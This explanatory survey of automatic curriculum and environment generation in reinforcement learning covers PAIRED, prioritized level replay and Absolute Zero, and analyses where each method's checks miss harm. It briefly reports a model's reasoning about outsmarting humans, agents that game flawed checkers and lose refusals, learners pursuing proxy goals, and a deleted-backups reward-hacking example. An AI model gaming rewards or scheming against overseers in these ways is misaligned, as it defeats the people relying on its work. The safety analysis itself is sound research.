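*Autonomous Task Sequencing for Customized Curriculum Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Narvekar, Sinapov and Stone, 2017) adapts the order of tasks to the learner, whereas a fixed formula gives every learner the same curriculum. The program gives the learner a limited number of steps to solve the target. If the learner fails, the program uses the 2016 operators to create source tasks and lets the learner try each one within the same limit. Of the source tasks the learner solves, the program picks the one that most changes the learner's behaviour in the target. For example, if practice on a source task changes the preferred action in 30 of 100 recorded target states, the task scores 0.3. If the learner can't solve any of the source tasks, the program breaks them down further, and eventually raises the limit.

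They tested this on a ten-by-ten grid where the learner had to fetch a key and open a lock while avoiding a pit. Three learners had different sensors or actions; one, for example, could use a rope to cross the pit. Each did best with the curriculum made for it. A curriculum made for another learner was usually worse and sometimes hurt performance, and training on three randomly chosen tasks generally just delayed learning. These comparisons counted the time spent in the chosen source tasks, but Narvekar and colleagues acknowledge that finding a curriculum takes so much extra experience that doing it for a single learner isn't practical. The search is also a safety risk on real hardware, because the learner has to attempt many tasks it isn't ready for.

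### Language models that write environments

All of these methods need someone to define the settings that vary. One method covered by the 2020 survey generates tasks mostly at random, and the designer also has to make sure that they can be solved. Language models can write code, which made it possible to automate more of this work. An early use was to write only the reward. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a system called Eureka in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it using training statistics. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks.

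*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the whole task. One model is given similar tasks that earlier learners solved or failed, and proposes a new one in plain English, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A second model turns the description into code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions that end an episode. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix the code.

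Another model then compares the task with its closest predecessors and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different. Faldor and colleagues added this filter because measuring learning progress doesn't identify which tasks are worth learning. For example, a learner could endlessly practise kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions, and each version might be learnable. Tasks that pass go to a separate reinforcement learning agent, which controls a simulated R2-D2 robot with six possible actions. An automatic success detector then checks whether the robot has done the task, and the result goes into the archive for the next round. Faldor and colleagues report that the system kept generating new kinds of tasks and adjusted their difficulty to what the robot had learned.

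No step in this loop screens tasks for harm. The filter selects for qualities such as novelty, surprise and worth. The model that writes the reward can include a penalty, and one of the paper's examples is an obstacle course that the robot must cross without touching red objects. But the model writes a new reward for every task, so a penalty in one task may be missing from the next. A separate cost function, as Ray and colleagues recommend, would apply to every task.

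*Eurekaverse* (2024) used the approach to teach a four-legged robot parkour. A language model writes programs that build obstacle courses, and revises them using text feedback as the robot's policy improves. The system has to generate many courses to find useful ones. The resulting policy outperformed policies trained on human-designed courses, in simulation and in the real world. The system selects courses that help the robot learn, but does not select for safety. If the robot learned to land badly in the simulator, that habit would carry over to the real robot.

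*SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) widened the setting to an agent that acts in many virtual worlds. Google's Gemini model proposes practice tasks for the agent and scores its attempts, so no one has to write a reward by hand for each world. But if Gemini misses a kind of harm when it sets a task, it may well miss it again when it scores the result.

### Training environments for software agents

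Much of the 2026 work is about agents that use software tools, for example to search a database or repair a program. The learner is now usually a language model, and another model writes its environments, though in Absolute Zero (2025) one model does both. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 1,000 such environments as code backed by databases, and trained agents on 1,024 running copies at each step. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes over 10,000 environments built from real software problems in nine programming languages.

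At this scale, nobody can check every task by hand, so programs filter them. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) has a model rewrite a task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests together. The task enters the training pool only if it runs and the reference solution gets the full reward of 1 on the tests. Another check, for "path safety", presumably keeps the generated files inside their own folder. This protects the computer running the training, but doesn't restrict what the task asks the learner to do.

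*AutoGym* (2026) criticises many recent systems for writing a task before establishing that the environment contains a valid solution. Its pipeline starts with a blueprint that specifies the acceptable solutions and how to verify them, then builds the environment. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the reverse of task simplification. It starts with a solved task and makes it harder by adding irrelevant tools, vague requests and faulty tool outputs, without changing the correct answer. Most attempts can therefore be scored against the known answer, and a judge model handles special cases such as noticing an error.

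These checks establish that a task can be solved and graded, but not that every passing solution is harmless. Suppose the task is to free up disk space and the test measures only the free space. The reference solution deletes temporary files and gets a reward of 1. A learner that deletes the backups also gets 1, and training makes it more likely to do so again. The *GLM-5* environments have a partial safeguard against such damage. Besides tests that fail before a repair and should pass after it, they include tests that pass before the repair and should still pass afterwards. These can catch a repair that breaks something else, but only if a test covers what broke.

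Mistake-based practice has also reappeared here. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLI-Gym, in which agents deliberately break command-line environments to produce data about errors. Doing this with software is much safer than with a robot, because a program can copy a working system as many times as it needs and discard the broken copies.

That protection depends on keeping the learner away from live systems, which limits how realistic the practice can be. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) notes that environments written as code behave consistently but can cover only domains that someone can specify in a program. It instead uses a language model to imitate the environment's responses, including those of search engines and live services. *EnvFactory* (2026) argues that such simulators can make things up, and builds working environments from online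 resources instead. *ToolSpace* (2026) uses records of actual tool use to make practice realistic. In each case the learner can delete an invented customer's records without hurting anyone. The test that came with the task determines whether the learner should be rewarded for doing so, and the agent may later have access to real customers' records.

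## Asymmetric self-play and PAIRED: one agent sets tasks for another

The generator can also be a reinforcement learning agent with its own reward for setting tasks. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced such a method, with two agents called Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by doing it. She controls the robot or game character for a while and then stops, and Bob takes over the same body. In the *reverse* version, Bob has to return everything to the way Alice found it. In the *repeat* version, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. One test environment was a maze with a light switch and a second switch that opens a door. If Alice opens the door and turns off the light, Bob has to shut the door and turn the light back on in the reverse version, or do what she did in the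 repeat version.

This practice needs no reward from the environment. Bob, who is the learner, alternates it with episodes of the target task, such as reaching a flag behind the door, and Alice takes no part in those. (In Absolute Zero, a later case, one language model plays both parts.)

### How Alice and Bob earn their rewards

The two rewards depend only on time:

R_B = −γ·t_B

R_A = γ·max(0, t_B − t_A)

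Here t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and γ is a constant that keeps these rewards on the same scale as the target task's. Bob does best by finishing quickly, and Alice does best when Bob takes much longer than she did. Together they have at most t_Max steps. If Bob runs out of time, t_B counts as t_Max − t_A, so Alice's reward for a task that Bob fails is

R_A = γ·max(0, t_Max − 2t_A)

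In the maze, t_Max was 80 and γ was 0.1. A 10-step task that Bob fails therefore earns Alice 6, a 30-step one earns her 2, and one of 40 steps or more earns her nothing. If Bob completes her 10-step task in 12 steps, she gets only 0.2. Alice's best choice is the shortest task that Bob can't do yet, and once he has learned it she has to find another. In one training run, she touched no objects at first, then used one, and later two and three.

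Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that this game can in principle teach Bob to get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. Suppose neither agent can improve while the other stays the same. Alice's reward must then be zero, because a positive reward would mean that she did some task faster than Bob, and Bob could improve by taking her route. If Bob were still slower than necessary at some task, Alice could raise her reward above zero by setting that task and doing it faster. She can't improve, so there is no such task.

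The argument assumes a finite, deterministic environment, starting states that cover all of it, and policies stored as tables. Real learners change their policies in small steps, and Alice can settle on one kind of task. With a simulated swimming worm, she mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction. Florensa and colleagues, whose Goal GAN beat asymmetric self-play in the ant experiments, also suggested that the game was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's policy, which they considered unlikely in practice.

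With self-play, Bob learned the light-switch maze much faster than by training on the target task alone. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, self-play did about as well as two leading exploration methods, while direct training failed. In a simple hallway, even an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first, but she held him back later because random steps rarely lead far from the start.

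These comparisons don't count the self-play training steps, so they show only weak transfer. In one of the worm experiments, self-play made up three quarters of the training steps.

### A task Alice has done may still be harmful

Alice's own run shows that her task is possible, provided that Bob can undo her actions in the reverse version, or that the environment can be reset in the repeat version. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version in Mountain Car, because rolling back down the hill is far easier than climbing it.

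Suppose Alice and Bob play the reverse version in a room with a fragile vase. Alice breaks the vase in two steps, and Bob spends the remaining 78 steps failing to mend it. With the maze's settings, Alice earns 7.6, close to the maximum. The reward therefore favours quick, irreversible damage over almost anything else she could do.

A reset repairs the vase, but it also makes breaking it a valid task. Alice's final state now includes a broken vase, so Bob has to break his copy to match it, and he earns more reward for doing so sooner. If the program compares only the robot's position, Bob gets the same reward whether he breaks the vase or avoids it. In both versions, Alice reaching a state shows only that the state is reachable.

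The worm experiment did contain a hazard in its target task, where the worm gained 1 for eating a green apple and lost 1 for touching a red bomb. Self-play had no bombs, so that practice was safe, but Bob could learn only how to swim from it and had to learn about bombs in the target task.

### A robot arm that sets its own puzzles

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applies the method to a simulated robot arm at a table. Alice moves objects for a fixed number of steps, and Bob must then produce the same arrangement from the same starting position. Every object must be within 4 centimetres of its target position and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target orientation. Alice can set five goals in a row, and later goals can build on earlier ones.

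The program checks each goal before Bob tries it. If no object has moved, or if one has fallen off the table, the goal is invalid and the episode ends. A goal with an object outside the area that the arm can reach and the camera can see is allowed but carries a penalty. Alice's rewards are:

| Alice's goal | Bob fails | Bob succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 6 | 1 |
| Valid, but outside the area | 3 | −2 |
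| Invalid | 0 | 0 |

The invalid goals never reach Bob, whereas the penalty only lowers Alice's reward for out-of-area goals. If Bob fails one in ten ordinary goals, those earn Alice 1.5 on average. If he fails four in five of the out-of-area goals, those earn her 2 even after the penalty, so she should still set them. Plappert and colleagues introduced these checks to keep goals useful, but a penalty for dangerous goals would have the same weakness. A generator rewarded for difficulty would still gain by setting a dangerous goal whenever the extra reward for its difficulty exceeded the fixed penalty.

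When Bob fails a goal, the program also trains him to imitate the actions Alice took to reach it. Without this imitation, he failed every test task. Alice's reward doesn't depend on how she reaches her final state, and Bob learns to copy her whole route. If she knocked over a glass on the way, he would learn to do the same.

Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on goals they had designed by hand and kept out of training. In tasks with one or two blocks, Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack them. A learner trained directly on the test tasks made no progress, and the best hand-designed curricula never taught the arm to pick up or stack blocks. The team had put a fair amount of work into these alternatives, but neither alternative had Alice's demonstrations to imitate, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of her goals from that of her demonstrations.

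In a larger experiment with up to ten objects of many shapes, one policy did reasonably well at many new tasks. It had trouble with rolling balls, arched blocks that fit together into a rainbow, and stacks of more than three blocks. All of these experiments took place in simulation because Bob has to start from exactly the same state as Alice.

### Why a hostile generator builds impossible mazes

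Alice can only propose states within an existing environment. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, had the generator build the environment itself. A developer supplies an environment with some settings left open, and the generator fills them in. In their main experiments, the generator builds mazes on a 13-by-13 grid by placing the learner, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks.

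One obvious reward for such a generator is the negative of the learner's return, which should make it look for the learner's weaknesses. Researchers call this *minimax* training. But an impossible maze minimises the learner's return, and it is easy to make, since two blocks are enough to seal off a goal in a corner. The learner then fails every attempt and has nothing to learn from.

Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that tries the same mazes. The generator's reward is the *regret*:

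regret = U(second agent) − U(learner)

where U is the return. In theory, regret compares the learner with the best possible policy for that maze. The second agent stands in for that policy, because nobody knows it. To reduce noise, both agents make several attempts, and the program subtracts the learner's average return from the second agent's best.

In the mazes, an agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9·(M/T) for reaching the goal at step M out of a maximum of T, and 0 for failing. The following three mazes are invented examples with T = 250. In the trivial maze, the second agent takes 10 steps and the learner takes 15. In the learnable maze, the second agent takes 50 steps, while the learner succeeds in only one of four attempts, taking 100 steps in that attempt.

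| Maze | Second agent's best | Learner's average | Minimax generator's reward | PAIRED generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial | 0.964 | 0.946 | −0.946 | 0.018 |
| Learnable | 0.82 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.66 |

The minimax generator gets its highest reward from the impossible maze. The PAIRED generator gets no reward for that maze, because the second agent fails there too. It gets its highest reward from the learnable maze.

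Regret is also higher for the easier of two mazes that the learner can't solve. If the second agent needs 50 steps in one maze and 150 in the other, the regret is 0.82 for the first maze and 0.46 for the second. As with Alice, the generator gets the most reward from a task just beyond the learner's ability, and it has to find harder tasks as the learner improves.

But if neither agent can solve a difficult maze, the measured regret is zero, the same as for an impossible maze, even if the best policy would score 0.8. This can stall training from the start. When Dennis and colleagues changed the generator to fill the grid square by square, the longest paths the agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps instead of 15. They suspected that a randomly initialized generator built mostly impossible mazes this way, so there was no regret to learn from.

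### Minimax regret

A *minimax-regret* policy keeps its largest regret, over all environments, as small as possible:

π* = argmin over π of max over θ [best return in θ − return of π in θ]

where θ is one setting of the environment. Dennis and colleagues compare this rule with two older ones using small tables of scores. Suppose a cautious policy scores 0 in both of two environments, and a bolder one scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. A rule that looks only at the worst score picks the cautious policy, to avoid losing 1. But the cautious policy's largest regret is 100, and the bolder policy's is only 1.

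Maximising the average score can also select a policy that fails completely in one environment. Suppose there are five environments. One policy scores 75 in all of them, and each of five others scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, with each failing in a different environment. These five policies average 80, so maximising the average selects one of them. Minimax regret selects the first policy, because its maximum regret is 25 and theirs is 100.

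In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only its own policy. PAIRED's main theoretical result is that the learner has a minimax-regret policy at such an equilibrium, provided the generator and the second agent also jointly respond to it as well as they can. Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the learner does at least as well as the second agent in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the second agent performs poorly. They also acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium.

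A further result is that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists. This requires the gap between the lowest success score and the highest failure score to be larger than the range of scores within either group. The maze reward doesn't meet this condition, because successes score anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 1, while failures score 0. The equilibrium result still applies to these mazes.

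The experiments tested the trained learners on layouts they had never seen. In a labyrinth designed by a person, PAIRED's learners reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials, those trained against a minimax generator in 10 per cent, and those trained on random mazes in none. In a harder maze, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the others never did. These figures come from only five training runs per method, with ten trials each. Still, random blocks almost never form a maze, so solving one at all suggests that the generator had been building similar layouts.

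Dennis and colleagues also tested a simulated hopping robot, with a generator that applied torque to its joints. Once a minimax generator reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible, and the resulting policy coped better with unfamiliar mass and friction settings.

### Keeping good levels instead of building them

Training a generator by reinforcement learning is slow, because it has to keep up with a learner that is itself changing. *Prioritized Level Replay*, or PLR, instead keeps random environments that turn out to be useful. Researchers in this area call each generated environment a *level*. In the original method, by Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, the learner sometimes plays a new level and sometimes returns to an old one, which the program picks with probability

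P = (1 − ρ)·P_score + ρ·P_stale

The first part favours levels with a high score. The second favours levels that the learner hasn't played for a long time, because their scores are out of date. In experiments on Procgen, a collection of 16 video games, ρ was 0.1 and the first part gave about 99.9 per cent of its probability to the top-ranked level. The second part therefore brings most other levels back for a new score. The method improved results only when it used both parts.

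While it plays a level, the learner estimates the return it will get from each state, and the level's score is the average size of the errors in these estimates. The errors are small if the learner has mastered the level, and soon become small if it always fails there, because in both cases it can predict the outcome. They are large when the outcome varies. PLR therefore tends to pick levels of intermediate difficulty, as Goal GAN does, but without needing a success rate.

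PLR raised the average score on new Procgen levels by 28 per cent over uniform random practice, and by 76 per cent when combined with a technique that varies the images the learner sees. In one set of mazes, a learner using PLR with 6,000 levels did better than one that sampled uniformly from about 4 billion.

Prediction error isn't regret, and this first version of PLR had no guarantee. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) made two changes that gave it one. First, they replaced the score with rough estimates of regret. *Positive value loss* counts only the cases in which the learner did better than it had predicted. *MaxMC* (maximum Monte Carlo) subtracts the return the learner now predicts on a level from the best return it has ever had there. If its best return was 0.82 and it now predicts 0.3, the score is 0.52.

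Second, the learner doesn't train on new random levels at all. It plays them only so that the program can score them, and it updates its policy only on replayed levels. This looks wasteful, but random levels pull the learner towards doing well on average. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a fraction p of the training levels maximise regret and the rest are random, then at equilibrium the learner's worst-case regret is within

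2·(B⁺ − B⁻)·(1 − p)

of the smallest possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this gap is 1, so the result guarantees nothing. If the learner trains only on replayed levels, the gap disappears.

This robust version of PLR beat the original on unfamiliar mazes, and both beat PAIRED even though they trained for 250 million steps and PAIRED trained for 3 billion. In a car-racing game, robust PLR also beat the original on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, after half as many policy updates.

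PAIRED did badly in that game because the generator found tracks that happened to suit the second agent better than the learner. The tracks became simpler over time, and the learner ended up driving poorly even on easy ones. This problem affects regret in general, since a large gap between two agents may reflect a quirk of one of them, with nothing useful for the other to learn.

The guarantee for robust PLR still assumes an equilibrium that training may not reach. The method also depends on random generation to produce good levels, which may fail when there are many settings to choose. On real hardware, the robot would have to attempt each new level at least once before the program could score it. A crash during that attempt would cause real damage, and the policy wouldn't learn from it.

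*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which relies less on luck. After the learner has practised on a replayed level, the program makes small edits to the level, such as adding or moving blocks, and keeps the edited version if its estimated regret is high enough. Difficult levels can therefore develop through a series of small changes. An earlier method, POET, also evolved its environments, but it trained a population of agents and needed someone to set the range of acceptable rewards. ACCEL trains one agent and runs on a single desktop graphics processor. It has the same minimax-regret guarantee at equilibrium, but it is not guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

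### Problems with regret and its estimates

Maximising regret can stop learning even when regret is measured exactly. For example, two mazes might look identical from the start but have the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other, with time for only one try. If success returns 1 and failure returns 0, a learner that turns left or right at random succeeds half the time in each maze, so its regret is 0.5 in both. No policy can get both below 0.5, because the learner can't tell the mazes apart. A generator that maximises regret will therefore never propose a third maze with a regret of 0.4, even though practice would reduce that regret to zero.

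*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on such a generator's levels stagnates early. The paper's remedy, ReMiDi, looks among the minimax-regret policies for the one that also does best on the remaining levels. In the paper's experiments, agents trained with ReMiDi kept learning after agents trained with ordinary regret-based methods had stopped.

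The scores used in practice to estimate regret have a different problem. *No Regrets* (Rutherford et al., 2024) found that they follow the learner's success rate more closely than they follow actual regret, so the learner spends much of its time on levels it has already mastered. This can happen with MaxMC because the learner's best return on a level it has never solved is 0, so the level's score can't rise above 0 however large the true regret is. Small prediction errors can easily give a mastered level a slightly higher score.

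Rutherford and colleagues proposed a simpler score, which they call *learnability*:

learnability = p·(1 − p)

Here p is the learner's success rate on the level. The score is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and to 0 when p is 0 or 1. It is a smooth version of Goal GAN's rule and needs no second agent. It outperformed the regret-based methods in several environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails. However, measuring p takes multiple attempts per level, and the score doesn't apply directly to tasks with graded results. The older scores remain common. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes PLR as typically using positive value loss or MaxMC.

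Selecting levels by learnability gives quite different results from selecting them by regret. If the best possible return on a level is 1 and the learner always fails, the regret is 1 and the learnability is 0. Selecting by learnability therefore excludes that level until practice on other levels enables the learner to succeed at it for the first time. This is sensible if the aim is fast progress, but it gives up the protection against rare, complete failures that minimax regret is meant to provide.

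The door that jams half the time, from Portelas and colleagues' objection to intermediate difficulty, is a useful test for these scores. Even the best policy fails there half the time, so a learner that follows it has no regret, and a generator using exact regret would correctly ignore the door. A generator using any of the practical scores would still select it. The door's learnability is 0.25, the maximum. MaxMC subtracts the predicted return of 0.5 from the best return of 1, which gives 0.5. PAIRED subtracts the learner's average return from the return of the second agent's luckiest attempt, which also gives about 0.5.

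### Regret and mistaken goals

A learner can become skilled and still pursue the wrong thing. Suppose the goal is in the top right corner of nearly all training mazes. The learner may learn to go to that corner instead of looking for the goal. This earns nearly the same reward in training but fails when the goal is elsewhere. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where the learner pursues a proxy that matched the intended goal during training.

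*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether minimizing an agent's largest regret can prevent it from learning the wrong goal. Suppose the goal is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes, and reaching it scores 1. A policy that always goes to the corner averages 0.999, and a policy that looks for the goal averages 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best, it can end with either policy. But the corner policy scores 0 in the rare mazes where the goal is elsewhere, so its regret there is 1. Requiring the largest regret to be within 0.01 of the minimum therefore rules out the corner policy.

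The study proves more generally that training which only approximately maximises the average return can produce goal misgeneralisation, while training which approximately achieves minimax regret can't. Seeking high regret should also help in practice, because the generator will propose the rare mazes again and again, giving the learner much more practice where the proxy fails.

The experiments used small grid worlds in which the proxy and the goal usually coincided. Learners trained on randomly generated levels pursued the proxy. Regret-based methods were more robust, but didn't always find a minimax-regret policy. The regret estimates may be partly responsible, since MaxMC estimates no regret for a rare maze until the learner has reached the goal there. Learnability would have the same weakness, because a learner that always goes to the corner has a success rate of 0 in the rare mazes.

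Even with a better estimate, the remedy also requires that the generator can produce environments in which the proxy and the goal differ, and that the reward is correct in those environments. If the designer never allowed the goal to leave the corner, the two policies have the same regret in every environment the generator can produce. If the reward omits something people care about, regret measures success at the wrong task.

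### When the reward leaves out harm

If the reward omits harm, regret can penalise caution. Suppose a maze has a short route of 50 steps, eight of them through a hazard, and a safe route of 150 steps. The second agent takes the short route and scores 0.82, while the learner takes the safe one and scores 0.46. The regret is the difference, 0.36, and the generator is rewarded for proposing more mazes like this one. The learner can reduce the regret only by crossing the hazard too.

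A maze whose only route crosses the hazard is worse still. A learner that refuses to enter the hazard can't solve it, but the second agent can by crossing the hazard, so the regret is high. PAIRED's filter against impossible tasks doesn't remove this maze, because it can be solved by causing harm.

Subtracting a penalty for each hazardous step from the reward would help only if the penalty were large enough. In the first maze, the short route remains better until the penalty exceeds 0.045 per hazardous step, and the threshold would be higher in a maze with a longer detour. A generator that maximises regret would tend to find those mazes, because a cautious learner falls furthest behind in them. Ray and colleagues described this difficulty with fixed penalties, but without a generator that searches for cases where the penalty is too small.

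A better fix would be to compare the learner only with policies that stay within the safety threshold. With a threshold of zero, the second agent would also have to take the 150-step route, and the regret in the first maze would disappear. The maze with no safe route would count as impossible and give the generator no reward. This fix would require the second agent to obey the constraint reliably, which current training methods don't guarantee. Whenever it cut through the hazard and scored higher, the program would record regret and the generator would propose more mazes like that one. Koprulu and colleagues later included PLR in their tests in environments with hazards.

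## Absolute Zero: a language model writes its own training problems

In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, or AZR, a single language model does the jobs of both Alice and Bob. It writes programming problems and then practises solving them. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers was already making language models much better at maths and coding, but people still had to collect thousands of suitable questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025, *Absolute Zero*) built AZR because they doubted that people could keep supplying these questions as models improved.

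The model is called the *proposer* when it writes problems and the *solver* when it answers them. Both roles use the same network, so training in one role also changes the other. The "zero" refers only to the problems used in reinforcement learning. The model learns from a great deal of human text and code before it writes its first problem.

### Three kinds of problem

Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. One program from the training runs sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies the smallest by n, the next by n − 1 and so on, and adds up the results. For the list [1, 2, 2, 3] it returns 1×4 + 2×3 + 2×2 + 3×1 = 17. This program can be used for all three kinds of problem:

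| Kind | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [1, 2, 2, 3] | The output, 17 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 20 | Any input that gives 20, such as [1, 2, 3, 4] or [20] |
| Induction | A short description and pairs such as [5] → 5 and [4, 3, 2, 1] → 20 | A program that does the same thing |

In induction, the solver sees only half of the input-output pairs and must write a program that is also right on the hidden half, so it can't pass by listing the answers it was shown.

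### From proposal to reward

Training can start from a single program that returns its input. The untrained model writes an initial set of problems, and then the same steps repeat.

The model first proposes new problems. For deduction and abduction, its prompt contains six earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one, and it responds with a program and an input. For induction, it gets an existing program and writes ten inputs and a description.

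Python then runs each proposed program. Absolute Zero rejects a program if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden module, or gives different outputs on two runs. The output of a valid program becomes the correct answer, so nobody has to write an answer key. Two runs are a weak test of consistency. A program that gives one answer nine times in ten and another answer otherwise would pass 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The list of forbidden modules reduces this problem because it includes Python's random number generator and clock.

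Next, the solver attempts each new problem eight times. If s is the fraction of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

The reward is 0 if the solver fails all eight attempts or succeeds in all eight. With two successes, it is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds exactly once, whereas Rutherford and colleagues' learnability score peaks at four successes.

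Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, which is true on average. If the solver's real chance of success is p, the expected reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. The second term is there because the proposer gets nothing when all eight attempts fail. The expected reward is highest when p is about 0.26, meaning the solver gets the problem right about one time in four. When p is 0.05, the average reward is only 0.29, because the solver fails all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

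The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, and a badly formatted response gets −1 in either role. Absolute Zero then compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of problem, so the reward for proposing an induction problem is compared only with rewards for proposing other induction problems. A single update trains the model in both roles.

### What the "safety" check blocks

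The ban on certain modules is the only part of the loop that Zhao and colleagues call a safety check. They say it is meant to stop programs from harming the Python environment they run in. The published list has 15 entries, some of which could affect the computer, such as `subprocess`, which starts other programs, and `os.environ`, which gives access to system settings. Others, such as `random`, `time` and `calendar`, mostly make outputs unpredictable. The list also includes `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, which scramble data irreversibly, presumably because they would make abduction problems practically impossible to solve.

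It is incomplete even for that purpose. The paper's text gives `shutil`, which can delete whole folders, as an example of a blocked module, but the printed list doesn't include it or any modules for connecting to a network. The paper describes the check only for proposed programs, although the checker also runs the solver's answers as code. Zhao and colleagues recommend running the code through an outside service for better protection.

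The check doesn't assess what the model learns. A program that prints today's date would fail, but one that ranks people by how easy they would be to defraud would pass, because it needs only lists and numbers. Failed proposals count as badly formatted, so the model learns to avoid the listed modules, but it learns nothing about harm. Zhao and colleagues also left out a common penalty for drifting from the original model, so nothing in the reward preserves the behaviour the model started with.

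### Results by model size

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six maths benchmarks written by people. The table shows average scores in per cent before and after training. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Starting model | Coding | Maths | Overall | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
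| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline result is AZR's overall score of 50.4 with the coding version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The previous best was 48.6, from a model trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, but that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5. AZR reached only 46.8 from the general version, so the curated problems did better from the same starting point. Curated problems also did slightly better with Llama, where a method called SimpleRL used them to score 20.5. From the coding version, AZR beat a method trained on 22,000 curated coding problems, which scored 44.3. Overall, self-written problems came close to curated ones and sometimes beat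 them.

The gains in maths are surprising because all the practice problems were about code. The untrained models may have known more maths than their scores suggest, which would explain part of the gains. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 7-billion one, which is odd if the tests measured only ability. Training may have taught the larger model to finish its reasoning and give an answer in a form that could be scored.

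Most of the improvement also didn't depend on rewarding the proposer. Full training raised the general 7-billion-parameter model's overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the same model to write problems, the score reached 45.4, so the proposer's reward accounted for about a fifth of the gain.

### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of the Llama run, in its reasoning about what problem to propose, the model wrote that it should design a ludicrously convoluted function and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and flag it as a safety concern.

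One transcript is very weak evidence of anything dangerous. The model had been asked to write a puzzle that a solver would usually fail, and the passage could just be an overexcited description of that task. Zhao and colleagues mention several such instances but print only this one, and they don't report how often they occurred or compare that rate with the model's rate before training. The transcript also doesn't show that the model would act on the idea outside the puzzle.

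The loop has a gap because it checks programs and answers but never the reasoning behind them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address how to manage a self-improving system safely, and say that such systems still need oversight. Later experiments, covered in a separate case, directly measured cheating on flawed checkers and a loss of refusals to harmful requests.

### Voting on the answer

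AZR can find the correct answer by running a program, but that doesn't work for an algebra problem written in words. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give the model a prompt that names only a topic and let it write the questions. They considered having the proposer supply the answers too, but the proposer and solver are the same model, so there is no reason to trust one over the other.

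They use a majority vote instead. The solver answers each question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. The proposer gets 1 unless the answers all agree (too easy) or all differ (too hard). R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains a proposer and a solver in turn, and also relies on a vote. As *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes it, R-Zero's proposer earns

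r = 1 − 2·|m − ½|

where m is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is 1 when half of them match and 0 when they all do.

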